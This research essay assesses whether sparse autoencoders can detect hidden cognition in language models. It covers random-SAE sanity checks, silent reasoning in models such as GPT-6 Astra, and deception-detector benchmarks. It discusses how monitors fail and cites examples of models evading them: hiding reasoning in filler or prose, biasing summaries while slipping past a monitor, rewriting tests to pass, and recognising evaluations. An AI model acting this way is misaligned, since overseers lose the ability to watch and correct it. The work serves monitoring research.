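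Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0. But they had the best results on absorption, sparse probing and several tests of disentanglement when L0 was between 40 and 200, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. A team that chose its SAE by reconstruction error alone would have rejected the design that seems better suited to monitoring.

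### SAEs with random parts

These tests are informative only if an SAE that has learned little does badly on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by training SAEs with parts fixed at random values. They made three kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
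- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE and 500 million training tokens. The best partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the Paris test).

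No single random SAE achieved all of these scores. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs across two models and three layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better on reconstruction in all 30, on sparse probing in 21, and on causal editing in 20. Training therefore helps, but often by less than one would expect if these tests measured how well an SAE had found the model's features.

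The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still align a direction with a feature much more closely than chance would. In the SAE with a frozen decoder, the encoder is still trained, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what labels describe.

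The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant comparison for labels, and it did worse, scoring 0.64 on sparse probing, where guessing would score 0.50. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability grade above 0.7, though that is still a lot for latents with random encoder weights. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match a recognisable concept by chance.

### Recovering known features

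Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each activation. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match for only three of the 3,200.

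In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. This fits the finding on Claude 3 Sonnet that rare concepts are the least likely to have a latent.

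The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions, while an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B means one active latent for every 14. But real features, unlike the artificial ones, don't occur independently, which makes merging and absorption more likely. TopK's advantage on the artificial data also did not appear in the language model, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to trained ones.

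### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the subject model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers with the same mean and variance, so the resulting models had learned nothing about language. They then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on these models' activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label and grade a sample of latents.

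In the larger models, the grades were similar whether the subject model was trained or random. In a control where a trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, the grades fell to about chance.

This suggests that much of what the grades measure comes from the text. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

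For detecting hidden cognition, whether a latent is active only when the text mentions a concept matters more than its interpretability grade. If a latent is active only on the word "bomb", an overseer could learn the same thing by reading the text. To reveal a hidden task, a latent has to be active when the text does not mention the concept, and standard interpretability grading does not test for that.

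### What the tests leave open and what steering adds

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. If a partly random SAE passes a test, then passing it is weak evidence that a trained SAE has found real features, though it may still have found them. Heap and colleagues likewise accept that some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. They note that an SAE might even describe a random network correctly, since the network preserves some structure from its input.

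Steering provides more direct evidence about individual latents. Researchers amplify a latent while the subject model is writing and check whether the output changes as expected from its label. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A correlation between a latent's activations and text about the bridge would not guarantee this effect.

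Steering can also reveal meanings that ordinary labelling misses. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. They suggest labelling such latents by their effects. They also warn that strong enough steering can make any model's output predictable, so fair comparisons must use equal steering strength.

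The evidence on how well SAEs steer models is mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines controlled a model's output better than SAEs did. In a reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributes much of that result to the benchmark's labels, which came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. With a different labelling method, SAEs steered about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The latents had more influence on the model than their old labels suggested, so at least some of the apparent failure came from choosing the wrong latents.

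A latent that steers a model well isn't necessarily a reliable detector. In steering, the researcher activates the latent, but a detector works only if the latent activates on its own when the model uses the concept. Amplifying an absorbed "deception" latent could push a model towards deception even if the latent never activates when the model writes a phishing email.

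## What changes when the model can reason without showing it

Most of the faults described so far appear in 2-billion-parameter models as well as in much larger ones. But small models are poor subjects for studying hidden cognition, because they can't do much reasoning without writing it down. To test whether anomalous concept detection works, researchers need a model that can silently pursue a second task while still answering the first normally.

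### How capable a model has to be

Colognese ran into this problem with the test he proposed in his 2024 post on the method, *Anomalous Concept Detection for Detecting Hidden Cognition*. He wanted to prompt a chatbot to answer a question and then add a related animal fact, but Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, could not follow the prompt reliably.

Even a model that passed this test might do very little hidden reasoning. When asked about rainbows, it might not represent butterflies until the token where the butterfly fact begins. Colognese notes that this is unlike scheming, which people usually imagine as a sequence of steps. A realistic test case therefore needs a model that completes several steps without a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

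Models from 2024 could not reliably reason without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on made-up facts, then asking questions that required combining two facts. In an invented example, a model learns "Anna's boss is Boris" and "Boris was born in Lima", and is then asked where Anna's boss was born. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was real.

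Planning ahead also depends on model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes correctly chose "an", and the one with 14 billion usually did. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

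### Working behind a row of dots

More recent open models can use meaningless text as working space. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler such as dots or "1 2 3 4 5" between a question and the place for its answer. In one question, the models had to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. The filler contained no useful information, but it gave the models more tokens to process before answering. The table shows their accuracy with and without filler.

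| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Find the last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. When they showed it examples and told it not to reason in words, it produced the filler itself in 71% of attempts, and its answers still improved. But Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable scale, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

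An overseer who reads only the text sees a question, some dots and an answer. A row of dots is conspicuous, so a deceptive model would do better to hide its reasoning in ordinary prose. Brauer and colleagues tested dots, counting and the alphabet, and found that scrambled sequences helped less. Their results therefore don't show how well prose would work.

### GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought

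The strongest evidence that models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from that month, describes running the model on 37 benchmarks with an instruction to give the final answer as its first token. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

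The aim was to estimate Astra's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model gets right half the time. This was difficult because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and tasks that easy don't show where a model starts to fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks.

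The evaluators then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the saturated benchmarks, the estimate was 9 minutes. Overall, they judged the figure to be 15 to 40 minutes, and they note that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

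The assumption of zero scores is plausible for a 96-hour task, but the number of imaginary benchmarks was a choice. With three imaginary benchmarks at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes and the interval runs from 10 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is about a minute and a half.

Astra's abilities are also uneven. Without written reasoning, it solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems and every problem in a test that chained up to ten lookups, but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids. A person may spend most of a 20-minute task on steps that Astra does in parallel or recalls immediately, so a 20-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra plans for 20 minutes.

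Commenters on the post disagreed about how alarming this is. One argued that a person needs only a few minutes to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help. Another thought that even an hour would be too short to make serious long-term plans against good monitoring, but worried about the trend.

OpenAI's model card for Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that can make AI more capable but obscure its reasoning. Colognese's judge relies partly on written reasoning, so it would have less useful evidence with Astra.

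The complaint that no model is capable enough to test is therefore out of date.

### How long a hidden chain can get

A transformer can take only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing a token. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, and it can return to the first layer only through a token that the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two points that a person can read, such as two written tokens. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

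Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At its maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model has a depth of 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model at its own maximum. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly across open models in recent years.

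The formula also helps explain the effect of the dots. Increasing the number of tokens from 1,024 to 131,072 adds only 140 steps, or about 1%, so extra tokens hardly lengthen the chain. Instead, they give the model room to do more work in parallel. This fits what Brauer and colleagues saw inside DeepSeek V3, where the computation over filler looked like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions.

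But depth only sets an upper limit on silent reasoning, and models may use little of the depth they have. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports experiments in which models had to discover a planning strategy from feedback on their final answers alone. GPT-4o learned to plan only two steps deeper than a small eight-layer transformer. Astra's ten chained lookups don't contradict this result, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the experiments measured what models could discover in training. A model can get much better at silent reasoning by making better use of its existing depth.

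A different model design could raise the limit on how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be. In a recurrent network, the chain can also run from one token to the next, so its maximum length grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the logarithm of that length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a text diffusion model, which refines its text over several rounds. The model's serial depth bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read what passes between rounds, but 1.1 times if an overseer can. A good method for reading that information would therefore leave much less of the model's cognition hidden.

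### Training text that doesn't match deployment

Capable models present several difficulties that would exist even if they hid no reasoning. One is that researchers have trained SAEs on text unlike what the models process in use. Anthropic trained its 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet without any text in the chat format, although Claude is a chatbot. OpenAI trained its SAEs for GPT-4 on passages of only 64 tokens. Current models often process many thousands of tokens as they write long reasoning traces, call software tools and read the results.

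This could matter a lot, judging by the frequency rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Suppose an agent represents the concept "nobody is logging this session" once in every 10,000 tokens. If agent transcripts make up only a millionth of the SAE's training text, and the concept appears nowhere else, its frequency in that text is one in 10 billion, far below the threshold of about one in 12 million for Anthropic's largest dictionary. An overseer using the dictionary would find no entry for the concept, even though it comes up ten times in a 100,000-token session.

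Short passages leave out a different group of features, because an activation at the 64th token can reflect at most 64 tokens of text. A feature such as "this contradicts an instruction from the start of the session" may never be active in such data, however many tokens the researchers use.

Training on the model's own transcripts is a fairly direct remedy, which most problems with frontier models lack. A company has plenty of transcripts from its own models. Outside researchers can generate them with an open model, but that is much slower than processing existing text.

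### Moving a dictionary to another version

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to chat or to reason. Reusing the base model's SAEs would save most of the compute needed to train new ones. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B reconstructed the chat version's activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the chat version. McDougall and colleagues gave their Gemma 3 SAEs extra training on chat conversations, but Lieberum and colleagues got their result without that step.

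This suggests that most of the common directions survive chat training. It is weaker evidence about rare ones, because they hardly affect an average reconstruction score. The features that chat training adds, such as those for a model's own rules or its role as an assistant, may be the ones an overseer cares about. The model can also start to use a latent's direction differently even if the direction itself stays the same, so the old label needs to be rechecked.

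The evidence is thinner for reasoning models. Goodfire trained its SAEs directly on reasoning models, which doesn't test whether a dictionary transfers. Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers over long traces, so it could change the activations more than chat training does. Researchers could check this by taking models that already have dictionaries and measuring reconstruction error and label accuracy before and after reasoning training.

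### Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts

Many of the largest models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. All the experts add their output to the same residual stream, so researchers can train an SAE there in the usual way.

The mixture-of-experts design could still affect which features the dictionary learns. If only one rarely used expert writes a certain feature, that feature will appear only on tokens that reach the expert, and may be too rare for the dictionary to learn. This is a guess based on how the models work, and few public measurements exist to test it. The design may also help an overseer, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque serial depth than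 dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Long contexts mainly lengthen the list of active latents to judge. At 300 active latents per token, a session of 100,000 tokens would produce up to 30 million entries from one site, and a judge that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise up to about 30 false alarms.

### Models that change or stay closed

On 1,000 GPUs, the hypothetical SAE from earlier would take about two days to train for one site and about five months for all 80, not counting labelling.

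Companies now replace models faster than that. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and by 22 September it had added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. A company that wants to monitor a new model from its first day has to begin the dictionary before the model finishes training and then keep adjusting it, or start from the dictionary of a closely related model.

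Outside researchers can't train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a closed model, because they can't record its activations. In the post on Astra, the evaluators could only send prompts and score the answers, so they could measure how much Astra does silently but not which concepts it uses. Brauer and colleagues could look inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 because their weights are public. Astra has the most impressive silent reasoning, but only OpenAI can examine it with an SAE, so outsiders have to test their detectors on weaker models.

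### Plans spread over tokens and layers

Access to the weights, a slower release schedule and training on the right text would solve much of this. Other difficulties come from hidden cognition itself and would remain even in a small open model with a complete dictionary.

An SAE reads one token at one site, but the steps of a calculation may be spread across several tokens and layers. Brauer and colleagues looked for these steps in DeepSeek V3 with the logit lens, which converts an activation at any layer directly into scores for the next token. When the model added two recalled facts over ten dots, the first fact was clearest in the early dots and the second in later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts appeared but the sum did not.

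To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced the values it had stored at the dots for one question with those from another, the donor question. In the one-fact task with 100 dots, this raised the donor question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the task of adding two facts, replacing the values only at the positions where the facts were readable produced most of the effect, and replacing those at the other positions did almost nothing.

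An SAE at a single late layer could catch the sum in this example, while one in the middle might catch only the two facts. That hardly matters for a harmless addition, but in a hidden plan the facts might be unremarkable and only the conclusion suspicious, so an overseer looking at the wrong depth would see nothing odd. Covering more layers costs money, and researchers can't assume that a good depth for one model suits the next. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where planning information is located as a model writes and whether it moves, and reports that whether a distinct planning site forms depends on the model's scale and architecture.

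Colognese's method collects entries from every token, which helps. But if "alarm" is active at token 200 and "switching off" at token 9,000, the judge can't tell from the list whether the model connected them.

Brauer and colleagues combined logit-lens scores from all layers and dots, subtracted the average over other examples to remove what they shared, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model. This judge identified the hidden intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, and controls showed that it was not simply working them out from the question. So silent reasoning in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can be readable. However, these tasks had neat intermediate values, each a number or a name, and a plan to mislead someone may not break down into such pieces.

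### Representing deception without deceiving

Even if all of this worked and the judge saw a correctly labelled "deception" latent at the right token, the model might be doing nothing wrong. It would also represent deception while reading a phishing email, refusing to write one, summarising a spy novel or explaining fraud to a customer.

The planning experiments show the same thing with harmless words. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. They found latents for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "an". But these latents appeared to represent the word whether or not the model was planning to say it, so an overseer who saw one active could not have told whether the model had a plan.

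Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes the model to produce the planned word later and also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. They tested this by changing the planning latents. Setting them to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it had correctly done so before, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly failed to write it. The same changes hardly affected sentences that needed "a", the more common choice.

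Researchers can run such a test because they know what "accountant" should lead to, whereas deception can lead to almost anything. An SAE can supply candidates for a causal test, but researchers can't tell from the list alone what the model is doing with a concept.

The problem is worse if deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 100,000, and the latent is active in 90% of those conversations and in 1% of honest ones, where deception comes up as a topic. If each activation raises an alarm, only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. Anomalous concept detection improves on this by ignoring the latent when the visible task explains its activity. If that removes 99% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, about one alarm in 12 is genuine, which a company might be able to investigate. These rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because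 researchers have few confirmed cases of a deployed model deceiving someone of its own accord.

Researchers can set up situations that tempt a model to deceive, but a capable model may recognise the test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned activations into text and found that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. So a latent that is active in such a test may reflect the model's idea of what the researchers are looking for.

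## How a weak dictionary delays the testing of a detector

To measure how well anomalous concept detection works, researchers have to try it on models whose hidden cognition they already know. Colognese designed such a test in 2024 but had no suitable model to run it on. Suitable models now exist, but their dictionaries are still weak enough to make the results hard to interpret. A test on deception also needs confirmed cases of deception, which a better dictionary would not supply.

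### The paired-model benchmark

*Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* proposes a test with two sets of models that appear to be doing the same task. The models in one set also perform hidden cognition that leads to a later outcome, while those in the other set do only the visible task. The detector examines each model without information about which set it comes from. It must flag the models that perform hidden cognition before the outcome occurs, without flagging the others.

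The time limit rules out detectors that only flag what everyone can already see, and including ordinary models in the test penalises detectors that flag everything. In a tougher version, a red team builds test cases to defeat the detector, and a blue team has to make the detector work on them.

Researchers also have to be sure that the first set of models performs hidden cognition, which is hard to confirm without a detector that already works. Colognese used a task whose output shows that the computation took place. A chatbot gets a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling it to end each answer with an animal fact related to the question. When a user asks what causes rainbows, it explains refraction and then mentions that butterflies can see ultraviolet light. The chatbot has to compute a fact that suits the question, though it may do so only at the last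 moment. A copy of the chatbot without this instruction only explains rainbows.

The detector skips the system prompt's tokens because they mention animals and would make detection trivial. The judge should flag a label such as "butterflies" as out of place in an explanation of rainbows.

The time limit needs a precise definition. In Colognese's sample answer, the fact begins "Speaking of light and color, did you know that butterflies". A reader would notice the change of subject nine words before the word "butterflies". If the animal latent first activates just before that word, the detector technically succeeds but adds little to what we learn from reading the text.

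### Checking that the latent isn't an echo

Skipping the prompt's tokens isn't enough, because a transformer also moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an animal latent could still be an echo of the prompt. To apply Colognese's test of removing the concept, a researcher could subtract the animal latents from each activation x:

x′ = x − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)

Here each z is the strength of one animal latent and each d is its direction. If the facts stop and the rainbow explanations are unaffected, the model was probably using the concept. If the facts continue, the latents may only have been responding to the prompt. But the facts may also continue because the dictionary split "animal" into dozens of latents and the researcher missed some, or because part of the concept is in the reconstruction error. A weak dictionary can therefore undermine the control as well as the detection.

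A third set of models would provide a control that needs no editing. Their prompt would mention animal facts but tell them not to add any. If the animal latents are just as active in these models, that activity is not evidence of a plan to add a fact.

Removing a concept does work in some similar cases. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the end of that line from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhymes of Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by steering latents for rhyme sounds.

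The rhyming experiments in *Where's the Plan?* show why the control is necessary. Probes could read the upcoming rhyme from the activation at the line break in large Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. The paper then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. The probes had found information at the line break that those two models did not use there.

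### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, model size was the obstacle to testing the detector. The largest open model with SAEs that Colognese knew of was GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters. Even Llama 2 7B Chat, which is much larger, was too unreliable for the animal-fact prompt.

That obstacle no longer exists, because there are now SAEs for models that should have little trouble adding an animal fact. Google DeepMind made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, and Goodfire made them for Llama 3.3 70B.

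Even so, nobody appears to have published results from the full paired-model test. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) probably came closest in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B's chat version to play a guessing game in which each copy gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the prompt or the fine-tuning data, so a latent for it could not be active merely because the model had read the word there. They then tried to recover the word from ten answers per model, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents.

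| Method | Models whose secret it found at least once in ten answers | Answers from which it found the secret |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Another model guessing from the hints, one guess | 95% | 54.5% |

The SAE did better than direct questions about the secret, which never worked. But a language model that saw only the hints did better than both methods of reading the activations, so an overseer could have found most of the secrets from the text.

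The experiment also left out much of what the paired-model test would measure. It included no ordinary models, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate, and it had no outcome to detect in advance. Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 because the secret words often showed up there, but an overseer facing a new kind of hidden task would not know which layer to read. The researchers also knew that each model was hiding exactly one word.

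### How errors multiply

Suppose someone does run the full test. The detector catches a case only if the dictionary has a latent for the revealing concept, the latent activates in time, its label is correct, and the judge notices it. The rates below are invented, and each applies only to cases that passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | Success rate | Cases still detectable | Cases lost at this stage |
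|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has a latent for the concept | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| The latent activates | 0.7 | 42% | 18% |
| The label is correct | 0.8 | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| The judge notices | 0.9 | 30.2% | 3.4% |

The detector catches only about 30% of cases, although every stage works most of the time. We can't tell what went wrong from the score alone, because a perfect dictionary with a judge who notices 30% of suspicious labels would get the same score. Improving that detector would require a better judge instead of a larger SAE.

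The table also assumes that the model uses an out-of-place concept whenever it performs a hidden task, which is what the test should check. Suppose the detector catches 15% of cases, and researchers know only that the four stages together would catch between 20% and 60% of out-of-place concepts. The model could then be using such a concept in anywhere from 25% to 75% of cases. Researchers couldn't tell from so wide a range whether Colognese's idea is sound.

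*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a miss of this kind. Models lied in a game while researchers watched Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these latents stayed inactive, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The result doesn't show whether the labels were wrong, more specific latents had absorbed the concept, or the models represented their lies as moves in a game.

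Researchers can find the weak stage if they know the concept in advance, as they do in the animal-fact test. They can run text about butterflies to see whether the dictionary has a butterfly latent, and train a probe for animals to see whether the concept is present when the latent is inactive. They can check the label by hand, then give the judge a correct label and see whether it detects the concept.

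Testing the stages separately also takes far fewer examples. In the table, raising label accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise the share of cases caught only from 30% to 34%. Researchers would need about 2,400 cases of hidden cognition for each set of labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. Checking the labels directly would take about 200 labels from each set.

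However, animals are a fairly easy subject for an SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts usually have latents, so a dictionary could do well on butterflies and still miss a rare or specific plan.

### How false alarms add up

The judge must also avoid flagging ordinary models. If 300 latents are active on each of an answer's 1,000 tokens, the judge has 300,000 entries to check, and wrongly flagging one in 10,000 would produce 30 false alarms. Even with 121 active latents per token, the average for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 SAE, there would be 12. Almost every ordinary model would fail the test. To flag no more than one ordinary answer in 100 at 300 latents per token, the judge could wrongly flag only about one entry in 30 million.

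This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but the same latent is often active on many tokens, so a sensible judge would consider each label only once per answer. If an answer has 5,000 different labels and the error rate stays the same, the judge would wrongly flag about 39% of ordinary answers, which is still far too many for an overseer to investigate one by one.

False alarms can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose it detects the revealing concept in 30% of hidden-cognition cases, as above, and has a 39% chance of raising a false alarm on any answer. It would flag about 58% of the hidden-cognition cases in time, but in nearly half of those it would have flagged only irrelevant labels. Researchers therefore need to record which label caused each flag.

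Better labels would reduce false alarms, since a vague or mistaken label can make an ordinary latent look suspicious. Researchers could also compare paired models on the same question and ignore every label that appears for both. This would probably remove many false alarms, but it would overstate how well the detector would work on a deployed model, because an overseer usually has no matching copy that is known to be innocent.

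### The shortage of verified deception

A chatbot that adds a harmless animal fact isn't deceiving anyone. To find out whether a detector would catch scheming, researchers need examples of models that are really trying to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

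Some deceptive behaviour may be closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, than to a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have worked out how to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

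Other apparent lies may be roleplay. In one prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whose President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that the documents were secure, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK scores this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed that it was an AI safety researcher.

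A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. If the prompt had changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, its false answers were mistakes rather than lies.

These ambiguities can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that out of 100 examples labelled deceptive, 60 are strategic deception and 40 are roleplay. A detector that perfectly identifies strategic deception would score 60%, while one that responds to any false statement would score 100%. A better dictionary wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the labels on the examples. An SAE might help researchers sort the examples, for instance with a "fiction" latent, but they would then be relying on the method they were trying to test.

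Labels are clearer when a model states in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive. But a test set made up of these examples leaves out deception that the model doesn't write down, which detectors of hidden cognition are meant to find. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most sophisticated known examples of deception still relied on written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's performance without a chain of thought makes it riskier to assume this will continue.

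### Planted and natural behaviour

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the behaviour themselves. They then know what the model is supposed to hide, can create a matching model without the planted behaviour, and can repeat the test as often as they like. But planted behaviour may work differently inside the model from behaviour that was not planted. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its models acquired their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, which may not reflect how secrets arise over several stages of training.

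Planting a belief doesn't guarantee that the model holds it, either. Smith and colleagues discuss a technique that fine-tunes a model on invented documents in which some claim is true. The model doesn't always adopt the claim, especially if the claim is implausible. They suggest choosing beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice, which would confirm the belief even if the model denied it.

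Natural behaviour is more relevant, but its cause is harder to establish. A coding agent that rewrites a test to pass it may be deceiving its developers, or it may have learned that this earns a reward. Smith and colleagues are still optimistic about studying such agents, because their actions can contradict their words. When a chatbot gives two conflicting answers, there is no comparable evidence of which one it believes.

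Researchers can also choose a narrower target that they can label. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and unspoken deception, labels the individual steps of AI agents that have a main task and a side task. A language model judges each step against rules for the side task. In another test, which involves an answer key, a program records the model's chosen answer and discards any response that mentions the key, so the remaining text doesn't reveal whether the key influenced the model. Labels like these describe what a model did, so researchers can assign them without a theory of the model's goals.

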